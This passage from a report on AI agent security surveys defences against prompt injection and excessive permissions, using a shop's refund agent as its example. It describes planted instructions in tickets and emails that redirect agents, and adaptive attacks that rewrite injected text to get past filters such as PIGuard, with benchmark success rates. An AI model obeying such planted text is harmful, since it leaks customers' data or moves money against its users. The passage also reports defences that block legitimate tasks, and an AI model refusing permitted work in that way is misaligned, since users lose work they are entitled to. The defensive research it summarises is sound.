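The shop's design has at least two shared faults of this kind. First, the token, the gate and the row rules all rely on the same login to identify the customer. If a flaw like ServiceNow's linked a stranger to Ana's account, all three would work as designed and still give the stranger Ana's permissions. Second, anyone who steals the order system's database login can bypass the token and the gate, then choose which customer's rows PostgreSQL returns.

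To find such faults, the shop can list what each layer depends on, including the credential, the customer number, the policy file and the administrator who maintains it. Anything that several layers depend on needs extra protection. The shop could give the ticket search a separate database login that cannot read orders, and could ask Ana to log in again before it changes the card that receives her refunds. Each separation adds a credential or policy to maintain, so it makes sense to start where a single fault would expose every customer.

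### From the approved policy to the actual controls

Layers can also fail without any attack on them, because a restriction gets lost between the policy somebody approved and the controls that enforce it. Zhou and Zhang state the condition for avoiding this:

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

*P* is the approved policy, and M(P) stands for the credentials and rules that implement it. E is the set of effects those controls allow, and α translates these effects into the policy's terms. ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects the policy permits. The policy must permit every effect the controls allow.

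Zhou and Zhang's example is a user who approves sending a summary, S, to Alice. The system records this correctly but then issues a credential with a general permission to send mail:

permitted by the policy = {send S to Alice}

allowed by the controls = {send any text to any address}

The mail service can check this credential correctly and still deliver the summary to Bob, or send Alice a different document. The credential doesn't restrict the recipient or the content, so verifying its signature more carefully would not help. Either the mail service has to receive those restrictions as conditions, or another component has to enforce them before the request arrives.

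The reverse mismatch is safe. Controls that allow less than the policy block some useful work but do not exceed anyone's permission.

Whether the shop meets the condition depends on what counts as the approved policy. Its standing policy might allow refunds on a customer's own orders, up to the price or 100 euros, whichever is lower, and the controls match that. But Ana asked only for 60 euros on order 1041, and the controls would also allow a refund on order 987. To allow only what she asked for, the shop would have to turn her request into a policy. A form with fields for the order and the amount could do this reliably, but if a language model interprets free text instead, any mistakes it makes become part of the policy.

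A program can check the condition only if the policy and the description of each tool's effects are in a sufficiently simple formal language, the translation includes every possible effect, and nothing can bypass the controls. The descriptions also go out of date. A tool's maker can change it to forward data to an outside service without changing its name or arguments, so Zhou and Zhang want developers to compare the effects of each new version with what users approved.

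### Information-flow control

Ana's address could leak without any single step breaking a rule, because the agent is allowed to read the address and to write replies. Information-flow control deals with this by labelling data and checking the labels before the agent sends the data or acts on it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares this with a sandbox and says a sandbox that permits email cannot stop a plausible email full of sensitive data.

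CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), a design from 2025, divides the agent into parts. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, the parts work together like this:

1. A privileged model turns the user's request into a plan, written as a program that calls tools. It never reads untrusted text.
2. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and extracts the values that the program needs.
3. An interpreter runs the program. It stores each value together with its sources and the people who may read it.
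4. Before every tool call, the interpreter applies a policy to the tool, the arguments and their labels, and allows or refuses the call.

A malicious ticket that reaches the quarantined model can change an extracted value but cannot add a step to the program. If only Ana and the shop's staff may read her address, the interpreter blocks it from going into a reply on a stranger's ticket.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present Fides, a Microsoft design that keeps closer to the ordinary agent loop. It labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and lists its permitted readers. Anything that combines two pieces is untrusted if either one is, and only people who may read both may read the result:

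readers(x combined with y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Fides then enforces two main rules. The agent may take a consequential action only on the basis of trusted data, and it may send data only if:

readers of the channel ⊆ permitted readers of the data

A simple version of this would soon leave an agent unable to act, because one untrusted ticket in the prompt would make everything after it untrusted. Fides therefore stores the ticket's text in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to a tool without reading the text. It can also query a quarantined model that has no tools, and restrict the form of the answer. A yes or no carries only one bit of information, so a policy may allow the agent to act on it.

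The shop could use this to ask whether any ticket reports damage to order 1041. An attacker could not use the answer to supply a different order number, but a ticket with a false damage report would still produce a "yes", and Ana would get her refund. Zhou and Zhang raise the same problem with a source that may only answer yes or no when asked whether a draft is approved for release. A "yes" alone is enough to leak the draft, so the system also has to check whether that source has the authority to approve it.

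Costa and colleagues acknowledge that Fides tracks only direct flows, so someone who can observe which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still learn something about the hidden data. Labels can also be lost when data leaves the agent's memory. *Flowsh* (2026) extends the approach to agents that run shell commands. It keeps labels on files between sessions, holds back changes to files until it has checked them, and checks network requests before forwarding them.

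These designs require control over the whole agent. Supabase recommends CaMeL only to developers who run the full system, including the language model. A company that rents a finished agent usually cannot rebuild it this way.

### What to measure

Five measurements show whether a combined design works:

- **Attack success** is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal.
- **Task completion** is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent finishes, with and without an attack.
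- **False refusals** are legitimate calls that the controls block.
- **Reach** is everything a fully hijacked agent could do with its credentials.
- **Unchecked paths** are routes to the data that avoid the enforcement point.

An attack success rate means little without a task completion rate, because a system that refuses every request also blocks every attack. The resources an agent can reach and the paths that no check covers need separate tests. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may have excessive permissions that it never uses in a normal run, so the results would not reveal them.

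Measuring reach means working out the left side of Zhou and Zhang's condition. The shop could write a script that uses the agent's real credentials to try every tool on Ana's records and on her neighbour's. Any forbidden call that succeeds is a fault, whether or not a model would ever attempt it. Dantuluri and Sundi measured reach similarly when they simulated their broker.

*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) applies this kind of test to seL4, a small operating system kernel. The agent runs in an isolated compartment, and the kernel gives it channels only to the functions its task needs. A script inside the compartment then simulates an attacker who fully controls the agent, so the test of these limits doesn't depend on how well any model resists manipulation.

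Unchecked paths often result from how developers install a control. Progent, which checks tool calls, can run as a proxy between an agent and its MCP servers without changes to the agent's code, but the proxy cannot check tools built into the agent. Developers can cover those tools too by integrating Progent as a library.

Zhou and Zhang also want tests to include timeouts, withdrawn permissions and simultaneous requests, since many authorisation errors appear only under these conditions. They would count blocked attempts separately from violations that took effect.

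### AgentDojo and the early results

Most of the published figures come from *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark that simulates an office workspace, a bank, a travel service and the chat program Slack. The version Costa and colleagues used has 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that the benchmark places the attacker's instructions inside realistic emails and files. A program then checks what changed in the simulation, such as whether money has moved, so no language model has to judge the outcome.

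In 2024, GPT-4o completed 69.0% of tasks without an attack and 50.1% under attack. Attacks succeeded in 47.7% of cases against GPT-4o and 11.3% against Claude 3 Opus. The automatic scoring makes some mistakes. Costa and colleagues inspected 160 attacks that it had counted as successful against a basic agent and confirmed 152. *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports cases in which a harmful call ran but the scoring did not count the attack as successful, because the attacker's full goal also required data that the agent had not yet retrieved.

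*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write a policy for each task and update it as the agent learns more. An SMT solver, which is a conventional program, checks whether each update adds permissions. If it does, the update needs approval. If it only removes permissions, Progent applies it automatically. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list from an email. The list mentions posting on Slack, so the model proposes an update that adds Slack, which needs approval. Progent automatically applies a later update that limits posts to the user's own account.

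Progent reduced attack success with GPT-4o from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, with little change in task completion. On the ASB benchmark, attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these tests, every addition to the policy was approved automatically to simulate a careless user. When a person reviewed the policies, attack success on AgentDojo fell to zero. Only 6% of updates needed approval, few enough that a user might read them, but a mistaken approval can still let an attack through.

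Fides prevented all 152 of the genuine attacks that had succeeded against the basic agent. Hiding untrusted text in variables accounted for most of this, since only 21 attacks succeeded when the researchers switched the rules off. The rules stopped those 21. The table gives the percentage of tasks that GPT-4o completed without an attack:

| | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
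| Basic agent, no rules | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic agent with the rules | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| Fides with the rules | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Fides regained some of the performance lost to the rules, except in travel, where many tasks use tools that the rules allow even after the agent has read untrusted text. Switching to a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, raised Fides's travel score from 41% to 68%. Many of the remaining failures were intended, such as refusing to follow payment instructions in a file.

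The zero for Fides comes with a large qualification, because Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. The labels therefore covered every attack in the test, whereas a shop has to guess which fields an attacker might write to.

### Attacks that adapt to the defence

AgentDojo's standard attack uses fixed text, so a filter can do well by recognising its wording. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to revise the planted text using the success rates of earlier versions, and tested ten defences on five models. PIGuard, a filter that detects injected instructions, blocked every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the adapted attacks succeeded.

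The table pools their results over AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel tasks for DeepSeek-v4-Flash, one of the newer models in the study. DRIFT limits an agent to a plan based on the user's request, and ROPE checks whether sensitive values came from the user:

| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5% | 22.6% | 16.5% |
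| PIGuard | 45.6% | 0.0% | 10.5% |
| Progent | 78.9% | 2.8% | 4.6% |
| DRIFT | 59.6% | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| ROPE | 73.7% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| CaMeL | 38.6% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

CaMeL gave the best protection but completed the fewest tasks. Progent and ROPE stopped most attacks while losing far fewer tasks. ROPE's result warrants some caution because AutoDojo and ROPE share several authors.

The share of tasks CaMeL completes depends partly on how well its tools are described. Before a tool runs, CaMeL's privileged model has to write a program that processes the tool's output, so it needs a description of the output's format. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, reports that AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions lack this information and that CaMeL needs it to complete a reasonable share of tasks. A developer has to write these descriptions only once for each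 set of tools.

Progent did much worse on the more open-ended tasks of AgentDyn, another benchmark. When Ma and colleagues added Progent, task completion without an attack fell from 46.7% to 6.7% with GPT-4o-mini and from 36.7% to 1.7% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. With ROPE, the completion rates were 43.3% and 25.0%, respectively. A shop that relied on Progent's good results from AgentDojo could therefore end up with an agent that rarely completes its tasks.

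Attacks also succeed more often when the user's request leaves more open. Without a defence, fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 43.3% of cases when the user specified the action and all its details. The rate was 63.9% when the agent had to find some details elsewhere, and 87.5% when the user left the action itself open, as in a request to do everything on a to-do list. The last figure comes from only 24 cases, but the pattern is plausible, because a planted instruction looks less out of place when the user has asked the agent to follow instructions it finds. A refund form would therefore also help the shop by reducing how much depends on the text of a ticket.

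### Stronger models and untested users

Better models change how much protection a defence adds relative to the legitimate work it blocks. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested two current models on 20 combinations of a banking task and AgentDojo's standard attack. Without a defence, no attack succeeded on either model. With spotlighting, a defence that marks untrusted text in the prompt, two attacks succeeded on one of the models. With an external gateway that checked each call, no attack succeeded, but task completion fell from 100% to 80% because the gateway blocked a legitimate first payment to a new recipient. The gateway also blocked seven calls that would have helped the attacker.

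Twenty cases are too few to establish that the models are safe. Even if attacks had a true success rate of 14%, all twenty would fail about 5% of the time (0.86^20). But the result shows why attack success alone is becoming a poor measure of access controls. As models resist more attacks on their own, a control has fewer to stop in a test, but it still causes false refusals. Its main benefit is then to limit the reach of the rare attack that succeeds, and measuring reach would show that benefit.

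Even a weak model is fairly safe in these tests when the policies are carefully written. *Bounded Agents* compared its system with Progent, using manual policies, and neither let an attack through in any setting it covered. The choice between them made little difference in banking, where *Bounded Agents*' system completed 58.8% of tasks under attack and Progent completed 59.7%.

None of these benchmarks covers untrustworthy users, which the shop needs to test for. Costa and colleagues and Ma and colleagues both assume that the user is trustworthy and that attacks come only from outside text. That assumption suits a personal assistant, but it leaves out a customer who types her neighbour's order number. A system could therefore score perfectly on AgentDojo and still show Ana order 1042 whenever she asked. The shop would have to add tests with two customers and tests with customers who lie.

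### Official guidance

Official guidance on agents is less developed than the research. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has finished guidelines on tokens in general, which it announced on 15 September in *NIST Finalizes Guidelines on Protecting Online Identity and Access Tokens From Misuse* (NIST, 2026). NIST says the guidelines are meant to help organisations avoid exposing tokens to attackers. Token exposure was the problem behind the Drift breach.

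NIST's work on agents is still in progress. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper published in February, describes a possible project at NIST's cybersecurity centre. If the project goes ahead, the centre intends to build example systems from commercial products and publish a practical guide, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. One proposed use is software development, where agents write, test and release code, much as PocketOS's agent did. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). On 27 October NIST followed it with a blog post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second in a series on the identity, authentication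 and authorisation of agents.

Two other bodies have given more specific advice. OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes widely used lists of software risks, included "excessive agency" in its 2025 list for language-model applications. It advises developers to offer few tools, give each tool minimal permissions, run it with the user's rights, and have the receiving system, not the model, decide what to allow. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains the OpenID Connect login standard, published a white paper on agent identity in October 2025. It favours delegation over impersonation and regards existing OAuth methods as a workable basis for agents within one organisation, but treats chains of agents that cross several organisations as an open problem.
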